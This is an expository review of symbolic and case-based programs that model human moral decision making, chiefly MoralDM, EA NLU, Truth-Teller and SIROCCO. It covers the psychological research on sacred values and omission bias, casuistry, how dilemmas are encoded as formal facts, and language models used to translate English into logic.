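# Symbolic and case-based programs that model human moral decision making

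## The psychology and ethics behind the programs

From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, a few research groups, most of them in the United States, wrote programs that model how people make moral decisions. Most of these programs are symbolic, meaning they reason over explicit, readable statements and rules rather than numerical weights learned from data. Some of the groups drew on experimental psychology, which had gathered much evidence that people facing a moral choice do not simply add up the good and bad consequences. Others drew on casuistry, an old practice in ethics of settling a hard question by comparing it with particular cases whose answers are already clear.

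Programs that model human moral decisions have to account for choices like the one in this dilemma from the psychological literature. During a famine in Africa, a convoy of food trucks is driving to a refugee camp. You learn of a second camp that holds more refugees, and aircraft cannot be used. Sending the trucks there instead would save 1,000 lives but cause 100 deaths in the first camp. Would you redirect the convoy? Redirecting it would save a net 900 lives, but some people choose not to.

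To answer as those people do, a program needs the story encoded as formal statements about who lives and who dies under each choice. It also needs general knowledge that the story leaves out, such as that dying is bad for the person who dies. Programmers keep such facts and rules in a knowledge base, which the program consults. *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes a program of the same name that answers the convoy problem using a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts. But with facts alone, a program could only add up the lives and divert the food. It also needs a reason to give the larger number of lives less weight than its size would suggest, and a reason to treat leaving the trucks alone differently from sending them elsewhere. Psychologists had proposed possible reasons for both.

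### Values that people will not trade

Economic theories of choice assume that a decision maker calculates the utility of every option and chooses the one with the highest. Dehghani (2009), whose doctoral dissertation centered on MoralDM, objected that these theories leave out cultural norms, religious beliefs and moral rules, and so fail worst on moral decisions.

A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade off against other goods. Much of the literature uses the term "protected value", following Baron and Spranca (1997). *Protected Values* defines such values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. It traces the resistance to deontological rules, which are rules about what one may or may not do regardless of the consequences. On this view, a person who holds a protected value objects to taking part in the transaction, not just to its result.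 Baron and Spranca therefore predicted that holders would feel morally obligated, care especially about their own involvement in a harm, get angry when someone proposes the trade, and tend to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade is necessary. They also predicted quantity insensitivity, meaning that holders would give little weight to how many are helped or harmed.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock defined sacred values by how a community treats them. In his definition, as Dehghani and colleagues quote it, these values have a "transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs, or indeed any mingling with secular values". Tetlock called trading a sacred value against a secular one, as when someone offers money for a child, a taboo trade-off. He distinguished it from a tragic trade-off, in which both values are sacred. When Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had people read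 about a hospital administrator agonising over which of two dying children should get the only available organ, the readers felt sad and judged the administrator forgivingly, whichever child got it.

The convoy problem sets lives against lives. Tetlock would class it as a tragic trade-off, in which a person may weigh the numbers without disgrace, whereas Baron and Spranca's account predicts that people will refuse to weigh them. MoralDM's designers cite both definitions together and refer to sacred values throughout, but they wanted to reproduce the refusal that Baron and Spranca's account predicts.

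Quantity insensitivity is the property that matters most to a programmer, because it concerns numbers. People who hold a sacred value can see that 1,000 is more than 100, but the difference affects their answer less than it would affect the answer of someone without the value. The insensitivity is therefore a matter of degree, and MoralDM models it that way by comparing outcomes so coarsely that it can treat a large difference in lives as almost none.

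### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Even someone indifferent to numbers would need a further reason to prefer the first camp, and omission bias supplies one. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave an early demonstration in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one of their stories, a club tennis player is about to meet a far stronger opponent in a final and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient of the house salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. In both versions the player wants the opponent to get a stomach ache and the opponent gets one, but people tend to think the recommendation is worse. Spranca and colleagues interpret this as a useful rule of thumb applied to cases that do not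 justify it. A few of their subjects would even accept greater harm to avoid acting.

Ritov and Baron (1999) joined the two lines of work in *Protected values and omission bias*, and their scenarios became the larger of MoralDM's two sets of test items. One is the convoy scenario. In another, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two species downstream. Participants first said whether they would open the dam, then gave the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open it. Dividing that number by the harm of doing nothing, here 20, gives an index from zero to one, and a low index counts as insensitivity to quantity. A separate question identified participants with a protected value for fish, defined as those who called causing the extinction of fish species unacceptable however great the benefits. The rest either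 would accept it for a large enough benefit or did not object at all. Across three experiments, protected values were associated with omission bias, and participants who held them gave lower thresholds than those who did not.

This finding concerns a difference between people and does not show that most participants preferred inaction, though later authors have described it both ways. Dehghani and colleagues cite an item in which moving traffic-safety funds to another area would save 200 lives a year there but lead to 50 deaths in the old one, and write that the majority left the funds where they were. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, write only that some participants would not open the dam. Tanner and Medin (2004) write in *Protected Values* that people often refused to vaccinate when an epidemic would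 otherwise kill 1,000 children but the vaccine would kill 100, and that a few would have refused even if the vaccine killed only one child.

The index adds to the problem because someone with a low threshold may still choose to act. Suppose someone would redirect the convoy as long as no more than 300 people in the first camp died. That person scores 0.3, which shows omission bias, since someone who only counted lives would accept up to 999 deaths. But in the dilemma as worded, 100 people would die, so the same person would send the trucks. A group can therefore show omission bias on average while most of its members choose to act. The correlation supports the narrower claim that people who hold the sacred value are more reluctant to act. For the convoy, this may be close to saying that most people would refuse, because when Bartels and Medin repeated the procedure, so many participants held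 a protected value for human life that too few remained for a good comparison. MoralDM's designers, however, count an answer as correct when it matches the majority's, so it matters whether there was a majority on each item.

Researchers have since disputed omission bias. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the evidence for it came largely from one awkward question format, an open question about the largest tolerable harm. They instead asked people for a yes or no at several fixed levels of risk, and found no omission bias in vaccination decisions. Bartels and Medin then gave 74 undergraduates the convoy, the dam and a problem about logging, half of them in each format. With the open question, they again found that participants who endorsed more protected values were less sensitive to quantity (a correlation of −0.57). With fixed levels, participants who endorsed more protected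 values were more sensitive to it (0.38). They think the formats direct attention differently. An open question after an initial yes or no keeps people focused on whether to do harm at all, while a series of fixed harms presupposes that some trade will happen, so the people who care most about fish bargain hardest for them. Bartels and Medin compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may refuse to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, will want the best price.

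This is a problem for the programs. A rule that sacred values reduce the effect of numbers on a decision describes how people respond to one form of questioning, but under another form it would predict the opposite of what they do.

Tanner and Medin found that protected values can also favour action. They gave 78 students four environmental problems in which acting and not acting had equal expected results. Participants with many protected values chose to act 66 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those with few, and more often spoke of a duty to act. The measure may partly explain this result, because the study identified protected values by asking whether people should do a thing no matter how small the benefits, which is already a question about duties to act. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that protected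 values that require action are relatively rare, since an absolute ban on an omission would be a command to act and could create endless obligations. They also replicated the correlation between protected values and omission bias.

*Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), an earlier reply to the critics by the same two psychologists, reported new evidence of the bias using improved methods. They conceded that some people have the opposite bias, and they attributed omission bias mainly to the distinction between direct and indirect causation, and less to the distinction between acting and not acting.

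The most careful replication, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020), tested the tennis story. The researchers preregistered their plan and gave each of 313 Americans only one version, so nobody could compare the player who speaks with the player who keeps silent. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral, by a moderate margin of a little under half a standard deviation, and saw more intention and causal force in it. This result does not settle the convoy case, where the harms are unequal and the participant must choose. Evidence on such choices is divided. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two options side by side, their approval depended on total harm but not on whether the harm was done or allowed.

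### Means, side effects and the restaurant bomb

Omission bias cannot explain why people accept some harmful acts and reject others with the same death toll. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes between such acts. On one common reading, it holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. Turning a runaway trolley away from five people towards one is then permissible, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five. Killing a hospital visitor to share out the organs among five patients is not permissible, because the visitor's death is the means of saving them.

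The two stories also differ in a dozen other ways, however. *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (Waldmann and Dieterich, 2007) therefore uses pairs of stories with fewer differences. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first variant, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the rest. One person dies in place of nine in both variants, but the rescuer moves the source of the harm in the first (agent intervention) and the victim in the second (patient intervention). Three more pairs follow the same plan, with a train heading for a bus of ten passengers, a virus that threatens four patients with paraplegia, and a torpedo aimed at a boat with six soldiers.

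Students at the University of Göttingen each read all four dilemmas, either all with agent interventions or all with patient interventions. They rated whether a person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). Among the 56 students whose answers counted, those who read the agent variant leaned towards acting in all four dilemmas, while those who read the patient variant leaned against it. Overall, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.71 standard deviations, a very large effect.

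Double effect predicts the same split, since the guest on the bomb is a means and the guest on the patio a side effect. To distinguish the explanations, Waldmann and Dieterich gave 123 other students one version each of the train story. In an added variant, the side track loops back to the main line, so the redirected train would still reach the ten passengers if a bus with two people did not stop it. Those two people are now a means, although the rescuer moves only the train. Ratings averaged 4.85 for the plain side track and 4.74 for the loop, so using people as a means made almost no difference. The average was considerably lower, at 3.73, when the rescuer moved the people by pushing the bus into the train's way.

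Waldmann and Dieterich attribute the result to a narrowing of attention that they call intervention myopia. People focus on whatever the rescuer moves and compare its fate with and without the intervention. If the rescuer moves the train, they compare ten victims with two. If the rescuer moves the bus, they focus on the two people who would have been safe and will now suffer, and give less thought to the ten. The evidence against double effect is not conclusive. Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman ran a similar test with a looped track and got responses midway between the other two conditions. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this to wording, because that version described the man on the loop as a heavy object, and they accept that most people may still think it wrong to use others as means.

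Two details matter to anyone who uses these items to test a program. In the second experiment, even the patient intervention scored slightly above the middle of the scale, so whether people on the whole reject it depended on the sample and the presentation. Also, no participant chose between throwing the bomb and throwing the guest, although Dehghani and colleagues describe the study as if people had, and MoralDM does make that choice. The pilot work in Göttingen suggests that this difference matters. When people saw both variants, they noticed the similarity and applied their verdict on one to the other, and the expected difference disappeared.

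### Casuistry

Unlike psychologists, who study what people decide and why, casuists try to decide well, and they doubt that applying a general theory is the way to do it. Casuistry flourished in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, above all among Jesuits who trained confessors. The word has been almost an insult since Blaise Pascal ridiculed the practice in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) as a way of excusing anything. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with the US national commission that drew up ethical guidance for research on human subjects. They noticed there that members with very different convictions could usually agree on what to do about a particular kind of experiment, but disagreed about which principles made it right. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that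 moral confidence rests more on cases than on principles.

Their casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so plain that nobody seriously disputes it, and moves to cases that resemble it less and less, asking at each step which circumstances have changed and whether the change matters. In both the convoy and the traffic-safety cases, help would move from a smaller group to a larger one, and people in the smaller group would die. But food already on its way to a camp looks rather like a promise, and a casuist would ask whether residents of the first traffic area have any comparable claim to next year's budget. If they do not, the verdict on the convoy does not carry over to the traffic funds, regardless of how many people are in each group.

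The standing objection to reasoning from cases is a milder form of Pascal's. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and without a principle for deciding which similarities matter, a clever arguer can find a precedent for any conclusion. Jonsen and Toulmin answered that people with trained judgement can pick out the relevant circumstances, much as an experienced doctor does with a patient. But to build a program, someone has to specify which features it compares and how much weight each one gets, so the objection is also a design problem.

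### The main programs

Case-based reasoning, a close relative of casuistry in computer science, handles a new problem by finding similar past cases and carrying over what people concluded in them. Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren of the University of Pittsburgh applied it to ethics in Truth-Teller, which compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and later in SIROCCO, which covers engineers' professional ethics. Both programs lay out considerations for a person to weigh instead of giving a verdict, and the way to test them is to ask whether knowledgeable people find those considerations apt. MoralDM does pick an option, so its designers could score it against the answers of experimental subjects. It also uses past cases, alongside its rules about sacred values.

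A third group of researchers started from cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a whole mind that specify its memories, attention, learning and way of selecting actions. Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen described how moral deliberation might run in the LIDA architecture. Ron Sun and colleagues modelled moral judgement in CLARION, which is only partly symbolic because it combines explicit rules with neural networks.

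| Program | Date | Authors | Input | Output | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | 1995 | Ashley and McLaren | Two encoded cases about telling the truth | A written comparison of the reasons in each | Advises |
| SIROCCO | About 2000 | McLaren and Ashley | An encoded case from engineering ethics | Possibly relevant code provisions and past cases | Advises |
| MoralDM | 2008 | Dehghani and colleagues | A dilemma in simplified English, turned into formal statements | One of two choices, or none if rules and analogy both fail | Decides |
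| LIDA, moral deliberation | 2010 | Wallach, Franklin and Allen | A situation that the agent perceives | A selected action | Decides, in a design on paper |
| CLARION, moral judgement | 2010s | Sun and colleagues | A dilemma, with settings for the agent's motives | A judgement on the proposed action | Decides |

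## How a moral story becomes formal facts

MoralDM works only on statements in predicate calculus, a formal language for stating which objects have which properties and relations. The convoy dilemma, however, is a paragraph of ordinary English written by psychologists. Cognitive modellers usually translate such stories into formal statements themselves. MoralDM's designers, members of Kenneth Forbus's research group at Northwestern University, automated part of this work with a language program called EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding). They call the process semi-automatic because a person still had to prepare the text and settle ambiguities.

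### The convoy in EA NLU

A person first rewrites the story in a controlled English that EA NLU can parse. The controlled language restricts grammar but not vocabulary, so rewriting mostly means breaking long sentences into short ones. The convoy story becomes four sentences: a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine; in a second camp, 1,000 people will die; you can save them by ordering the convoy to go there; the order will cause 100 deaths in the first camp. The rewriters left out the remark that aircraft cannot be used and the comparison of how many refugees each camp holds. Tomai (2009), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding*, a dissertation on EA NLU, explains that they removed details with no bearing on the choice as MoralDM models it, instead of leaving them in for the program to filter out.

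EA NLU then parses each sentence separately. For each word, it retrieves every meaning in its knowledge base, each as a small template with empty slots for the subject and object. For the verb "save", Tomai and Forbus (2009), in *EA NLU*, list templates for saving a computer file, rescuing someone and keeping something. In "save them", the word "them" fits the object slot of all three, so the program cannot identify the right meaning from grammar alone. In the MoralDM experiments, the program displayed the candidate meanings and the experimenter picked the right one.

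Tomai and Forbus counted between 6 and 15 ambiguities of word meaning in each of the four stories they took from Ritov and Baron, along with others about sentence structure, pronouns and the scope of words such as "all". The possible combinations ran from about 63,000 for the simplest story to 694 million for the hardest. As Dehghani describes the interface, the experimenter could only choose among meanings of single terms and among ways of attaching a phrase to a sentence, and never edited the long formulas that EA NLU built from those choices.

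EA NLU represents a group of people as a set with a size. With readable labels in place of the program's serial numbers, part of the encoding of the 100 deaths looks like this:

```
(isa die-100 Dying)
(isa group-100 Set-Mathematical)
(cardinality group-100 100)
(relationMemberInstance isa group-100 Person)
(relationInstanceMember objectOfStateChange die-100 group-100)
```

Each line starts with a relation, followed by the things it relates. The relation `isa` means "is an instance of", so the first two lines introduce an event of dying and a set. The third line gives the size of the set, the fourth specifies that every member is a person, and the fifth that every member dies. A further statement gives the order to the convoy as the cause of the deaths. The size is a separate fact because MoralDM later compares numbers of lives.

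The story also describes events that may never happen. If EA NLU listed them all as facts, the same 1,000 people would both die and survive. So it keeps hypothetical events in separate containers and marks each container as possible or expected. The deaths in the second camp go into a container marked as expected, and the order and the rescue go into one marked as possible.

None of the four sentences mentions a choice, or the option of doing nothing. EA NLU has to infer both. The rescue prompts a search for some harm from which the 1,000 people might need saving, and their expected deaths fit. The order is only possible, and "you" would be the one to give it. From this the program infers that you face a choice, and it creates a second option, inaction, which it defines as not giving the order. The result, again with simpler labels, is:

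```
(choices selecting order)
(choices selecting inaction)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting order) save)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting inaction) die-1000)
```

The first two lines list the options. The third makes the rescue a consequence of choosing the order, and the fourth makes the 1,000 deaths a consequence of choosing inaction.

The full encoding that Dehghani prints places the 100 deaths in the wrong camp. It has separate labels for the camp to which the convoy is already travelling and the camp where the 1,000 people are, but it assigns the deaths to the second camp, which would receive the food. EA NLU resolved references such as "the first refugee camp" without help, so the program probably made the error, not the experimenter. MoralDM still gave the expected answer because its calculation uses the number of people and the causes of their deaths, but not where they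 die.

### What ResearchCyc supplies

EA NLU takes its word meanings from ResearchCyc, a large collection of everyday knowledge written as formal statements, which the company Cycorp made available to researchers. MoralDM's knowledge base is a subset of ResearchCyc that grew from 1.2 million facts in 2008 to 1.4 million in Dehghani's dissertation a year later. Tomai and Forbus put the total at around two million, including their group's own additions.

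ResearchCyc supplies concepts such as `Dying` and `RefugeeCamp` and links English words and phrases to them, so a death in the convoy story and a death in the restaurant story are instances of the same concept. The project added its own moral vocabulary to the knowledge base. Dehghani's appendix lists the added relations, including ones that mark an event as having negative value, a value as sacred, and an act as having high moral value. The modellers therefore wrote the few facts that MoralDM's moral reasoning depends on, while Cycorp supplied over a million others.

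### Encodings in Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

The two Pittsburgh programs did not take English as input. Somebody had to describe each case in the program's own terms.

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, illustrate this with Victor, a young lawyer in business for himself. A client needs a complex transaction, and Victor must decide whether to admit that he has never handled one of that kind. The encoding names a truth teller (Victor), a truth receiver (the client) and, in other cases, anyone else the decision affects. It links these people by relationships from a list of about 80, such as family member or seller and customer. The program groups these relationships under broader types, such as high-trust relationships. The encoding also lists the possible actions, which always include telling the truth and some form of not telling it, here keeping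 silent. Some cases add an alternative, such as first talking to someone else the truth would affect.

Finally, the encoding attaches reasons to each action. Every reason belongs to one of four general types: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Victor has four reasons for speaking up. He could win goodwill that may benefit him later, and he could spare the client some unknown future harm. The client also has a right to information as a consumer and a right to know about a professional's inexperience. Victor's two reasons for silence are money and professional standing. None of these six reasons appears in the three-sentence story, so the person who wrote them down had already done much of what an ethics teacher would ask of a student. Truth-Teller contributes afterwards, by comparing the reasons in two cases. McLaren and Ashley do not report who encoded the cases or how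 long it took.

SIROCCO's engineering cases tend to be longer and to unfold over months. McLaren designed an Ethics Transcription Language for it, which an encoder uses to retell a case as a chronology of simple facts. Each fact combines the people and things involved, a verb phrase from a fixed list, and an expression giving its time relative to other facts. The encoder also marks the fact that raises the ethical question. Timing can decide such a case. An engineer who tells a client about a conflict of interest before signing a contract has behaved differently from one who mentions it after the work is done, even if an untimed list of facts would be the same for both.

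McLaren wanted ordinary people to be able to enter cases, and a fixed vocabulary helps because it gives two encoders fewer ways to describe the same event. SIROCCO's facts are also closer to the original story than Truth-Teller's reasons are. An encoder records that the engineer found a defect and later kept quiet about it, and SIROCCO then looks for provisions and past cases that may bear on the silence. But the encoder still decides which events to include in the chronology and which of them to question.

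### Did EA NLU reduce tailorability?

Forbus, Lockwood and colleagues (2007), in *Machine Reading as a Cognitive Science Research Instrument*, give two reasons to automate encoding. Hand encoding is so laborious that it limits the number of stories a simulation can use. It also increases tailorability, the risk that modellers, knowingly or not, encode an example so that their program gets it right. For example, a modeller who knows that people are expected to leave the convoy alone could describe the 100 deaths as a killing and the 1,000 deaths as a misfortune. Almost any rule against killing would then produce the expected answer, so the success would be poor evidence for the rule.

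Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) write in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* that tailorability is "greatly reduced" with EA NLU, because several projects share the program and its knowledge base came off the shelf. The argument has some merit. The group also used EA NLU to simulate how people assign blame and revise their concepts, so a template for "cause" or "save" was not written for one dilemma. An experimenter who may only pick readings from a menu also has less room to shape the result than one who writes formulas.

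EA NLU translated only half of the scenarios used to test MoralDM. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues report that it translated all eight scenarios in the first test, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. The second test used all 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron's first experiment. EA NLU could not translate eight of these, so the researchers encoded them by hand. The other four were apparently the ones from the first test, which makes 16 different scenarios in all. The researchers call hand encoding very time-consuming but do not report how many hours it took.

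The results suggest that the researchers did not tailor the eight hand-encoded scenarios to their rules. The rules about sacred values gave the right answer on every scenario in the first test but failed on four in the second, so all four failures must have been among these eight. MoralDM solved three of the four by analogy with other scenarios. That success is harder to interpret because an analogy depends on how similar two encodings are, and members of one small team had produced all the encodings.

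Tailoring could also enter when a person rewrites the stories for EA NLU. Tomai prints the four Ritov and Baron stories next to their rewritten versions, which all follow one pattern. Something bad will happen to a large group or area, you can save it by a certain act, and the act will cause the same thing to happen to a smaller one. Two of the originals don't mention saving. In one of these, a logging company has the rights to 1,000 square miles of old forest, would accept 100 square miles of a national park in exchange, and will cut down all the trees on whatever land it owns. In the rewritten version, the company will deforest the large area, you can save it by trading a small one, and the trade will cause the company to deforest the small one. This is a reasonable summary, but it leaves out the national park and adds the word "save", from which EA NLU infers that there is a choice. The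 rewriting also makes the four stories more alike than the ones Ritov and Baron's participants read, which can only help a program that reasons by analogy.

Tomai and Forbus later automated the choice among readings for these four stories. Their method starts from the pattern that MoralDM needs, an action and an inaction with an outcome for each, and works backwards to a combination of readings that would make the pattern true. This is a form of abduction, which means reasoning from a conclusion to assumptions that would support it. It succeeded on all four stories after testing between about 6,000 and 105,000 assumptions, far fewer than the number of possible combinations for each story. Because the program chose the readings, nobody could favour a convenient one for an individual word. But the method assumes that the story contains a choice of the kind that MoralDM can handle.

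The 2008 papers do not report a direct test of tailorability. One such test would have been to have people who did not know the expected answers rewrite the stories. Another would have been to compare MoralDM's answers on hand-made and EA NLU encodings of the same story.

Human additions became more extensive in a later version of MoralDM. For the 2015 experiments in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus added two facts to every solved scenario that the program could draw on, one giving the right decision and the other justifying it. They compare this to a parent who tells a child a moral story and explains what was right and why. In the restaurant story, the added justification covers most of the considerations that a philosopher would raise. According to this justification, both options violate a protected value, and neither affects a significantly larger group than the other.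 The person who throws the bomb is directly responsible for the harm, but throwing it prevents a bad outcome and the harm is not the means of preventing it, so throwing the bomb is right. Blass and Forbus added these facts only to solved cases, so the program was not given the answer to the new case, but it could copy the principle of double effect from a solved one.

### Moral judgements inside the encoding

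Even an honest encoder has to take positions on moral questions. In the convoy story, the encoding makes the order the cause of the 100 deaths. The original wording supports this, since the people die "as a result". But someone could hold that the famine kills everyone who dies in either camp, and that the order only changes who gets help. An encoder with that view would link all the deaths to the famine and none to the order, and MoralDM would then probably count only the 1,000 people saved. Much of the difficulty of the dilemma lies in deciding whether diverting aid amounts to killing, and the encoder decides that before MoralDM starts to reason.

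The encoding also limits MoralDM to two options, ordering the convoy to the second camp or doing nothing. It cannot split the food or ask the first camp how long its stores will last, which a casuist might want to know. The psychologists had already excluded most such alternatives, so the encoding is faithful to the experiment. But it omits a consideration from the previous section, that food already on its way resembles a promise. The encoded facts include the convoy's journey to the first camp, but none gives the people there a claim to the food or connects their deaths with the lack of it.

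One story's encoding includes an explicit moral evaluation. Dehghani also tested MoralDM on Iranian stories, including the tale of the wrestler Pourya Vali, who loses a match on purpose after overhearing his opponent's mother pray for the prize money. The text given to EA NLU describes the wrestler's options and what he does, but doesn't call either option good. The formal version adds that losing with the intention of making the mother happy has high moral value. The modellers must have supplied that judgement, either as a rule or by hand.

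Different sets of rules can produce opposite decisions from the same encoded story, although they can use only the considerations that the encoding includes. When Dehghani put four of the dilemmas to people in Iran, most of those who held human life sacred chose to redirect the convoy, the opposite of the answer MoralDM had been built to give. Dehghani added rules that allow a sacrifice for the sake of a larger group, and MoralDM then matched the Iranian answers on all four dilemmas.

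MoralDM leaves out a part of moral psychology that may matter a great deal. The narrowing of attention that Waldmann and Dieterich propose, called intervention myopia, would occur while someone is taking in the story, before any rule applies. MoralDM receives a complete list of causes and victims, so it has to reproduce the effect of narrow attention with a rule that adjusts how coarsely it compares the outcomes.

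### Language models as translators into logic

Researchers now call translating ordinary language into formal statements autoformalization, and most use large language models for it. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, lists controlled languages among the early methods. EA NLU's simplified English is one such language. Language models do much of the work that EA NLU left to people. They accept the original story without a rewrite, and a current model easily interprets "save" in the convoy story as "rescue" rather than "store a computer file".

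Models are less accurate on longer and more technical material. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) describes their initial performance at translating English into first-order logic, the standard form of predicate calculus, as modest, and proposes a new way of testing meant to bring out their strengths. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) asked models to formalize a whole book on logic. It reports success rates below 26 per cent for every model, even with three attempts at each item. When the models worked as agents over several rounds, they could repair syntax errors but not mismatches of meaning, so more of their output was valid code but no more of it was correct. Irrelevant extra material also lowered their scores.

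Those figures come from models available in the first half of 2026 and from a textbook whose later chapters build on earlier ones, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would get four sentences about a convoy wrong. The kinds of error are more relevant to moral stories. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two experts examined 100 formal statements that models had written from mathematical problems. They found that some errors came from misreading the problem and others from expressing a correct reading in the wrong formal terms. EA NLU's misplaced deaths in the second refugee camp would belong to the first kind.

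Misreadings are hard to catch automatically. A computer can check that a formula is well formed, but *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that no automated system can verify with high certainty that a translation is correct. The paper also notes that one sentence may have several correct translations. In mathematics these are normally equivalent, so it does not matter which one a model produces. The two accounts of the convoy are not equivalent, because the order causes the 100 deaths in one and the famine causes them in the other. A language model that translates the story has to choose between them, as the researchers at Northwestern did.

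## Comparing two cases by their reasons in Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller takes two encoded dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints a few paragraphs comparing them. The text covers the reasons for honesty or silence that the two cases share, the shared reasons that are stronger in one case, and the reasons that occur in only one. McLaren and Ashley wrote the program for what they call weak analytic domains, such as law and practical ethics, where people must justify decisions by argument but cannot prove them correct by deduction.

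### The debt to HYPO

Ashley had already written a program of this kind for law. HYPO, the subject of Ashley's 1987 dissertation and of the book *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990), dealt with disputes over trade secrets. It described each dispute along a fixed set of dimensions, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret from its owner and what the owner had done to protect it. Given a new dispute, HYPO found precedents that shared dimensions with it and used them to build arguments, leaving the decision to the lawyers. It first cited a precedent that favoured one side, then answered for the opponent by pointing out differences or citing an opposing precedent, and finally produced a rebuttal. It could also alter the facts of a dispute to show what would strengthen or weaken a side.

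Like HYPO, Truth-Teller produces arguments in both directions and leaves the conclusion open. But a court has already ruled in each of HYPO's precedents, so a lawyer can ask for the same ruling again, whereas Truth-Teller's encoding does not record what the person in a case ought to have done. Truth-Teller also cannot vary the facts of a case, unlike HYPO.

McLaren and Ashley took their other model from the revival of casuistry in medicine. In 1988 the medical ethicist Carson Strong published a procedure in which a person facing a moral problem first identifies the relevant principles, the duties of their role, the available actions, and the morally relevant ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, the person then finds a paradigm case in which that action would be justifiable, and asks which paradigm the problem most resembles. Truth-Teller performs only the kind of comparison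 needed for this last step, on one pair of cases at a time. McLaren and Ashley hoped to build a fuller version later.

### From Victor and Terry to a written comparison

One published pair of cases includes Victor, the inexperienced young lawyer from the previous section, and Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore this. In the encoding, the league authority would receive the truth, and telling the truth would affect Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams. Terry has two reasons to report the problem, which are to set the children an example of honesty and to be fair to the other teams by following the rules. The two reasons to stay silent are to keep the team's competitive advantage and to spare Sammie distress.

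Truth-Teller first aligns the cases by looking for counterparts among their relationships, actions and reasons. Telling the truth is a possible action in both, so those actions align. No reason in Victor's case is identical to one in Terry's, so the program looks for matches higher up its hierarchy of reasons, which McLaren and Ashley based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Victor's client has a right to consumer information and a right to know about Victor's inexperience, and the other teams in Terry's case have a claim to a game played by the rules. These three reasons match because the hierarchy classes them all as fairness. Victor's income and professional standing match Terry's competitive advantage because all three are ways of producing benefit. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

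The next stage, qualification, estimates how strong each reason is. The program tags each reason with its criticality (how serious the consequences are), how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. The client's right to know about inexperience gets high marks for trust and duty because clients depend on professional advisers. It is also altruistic, and it rests on the principle that professionals should disclose inexperience to those who depend on them. Its criticality is average because the story mentions no grave consequences. Terry's reason about the rules gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are average between a coach and the players on other teams.

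McLaren and Ashley define strength with a rule. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of these conditions holds:

- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X ranks higher than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none of them.

Victor's reason meets the second condition, so fairness supports honesty more strongly in his case. The rule needs no numerical weights, but without them it leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. If two reasons are equally critical, but one is more principled and the other involves more trust, neither is stronger. Read literally, the rule also allows a contradiction. If one reason is more critical and the other rates higher on the remaining qualifiers, each is stronger than the other. The designers presumably meant criticality to take precedence.

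The program also qualifies whole actions. Both of Terry's reasons for telling the truth are based on principles, but one of Victor's, the hope of winning goodwill that may be useful later, is not. Truth-Teller therefore tags telling the truth as fully principled only in Terry's case.

In the third stage, which McLaren and Ashley call marshalling, the program selects what to include in the comparison. It first assigns the two dilemmas to one of five contexts. They are comparable if they have similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it, or if both have critical consequences. If they have similar reasons for only one of these actions, only those reasons are comparable. They are incomparable if they have no similar reasons for the same action, or if only one has critical consequences. Victor and Terry have similar reasons for both actions, so the program presents the similarities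 first and then the differences that bear on telling the truth.

Finally, Truth-Teller turns this material into English by following a path through a network of sentence types, with a separate part of the network for each context. The text describes the dilemmas as similar but distinguishable. It gives one argument that Victor has the stronger basis for honesty: the greater trust and duty between lawyer and client. It gives four arguments that Terry does: Terry can set an example for children, the competitive advantage from silence is probably small, all of Terry's reasons for honesty are principled, and all of them are altruistic, while Victor has a selfish motive.

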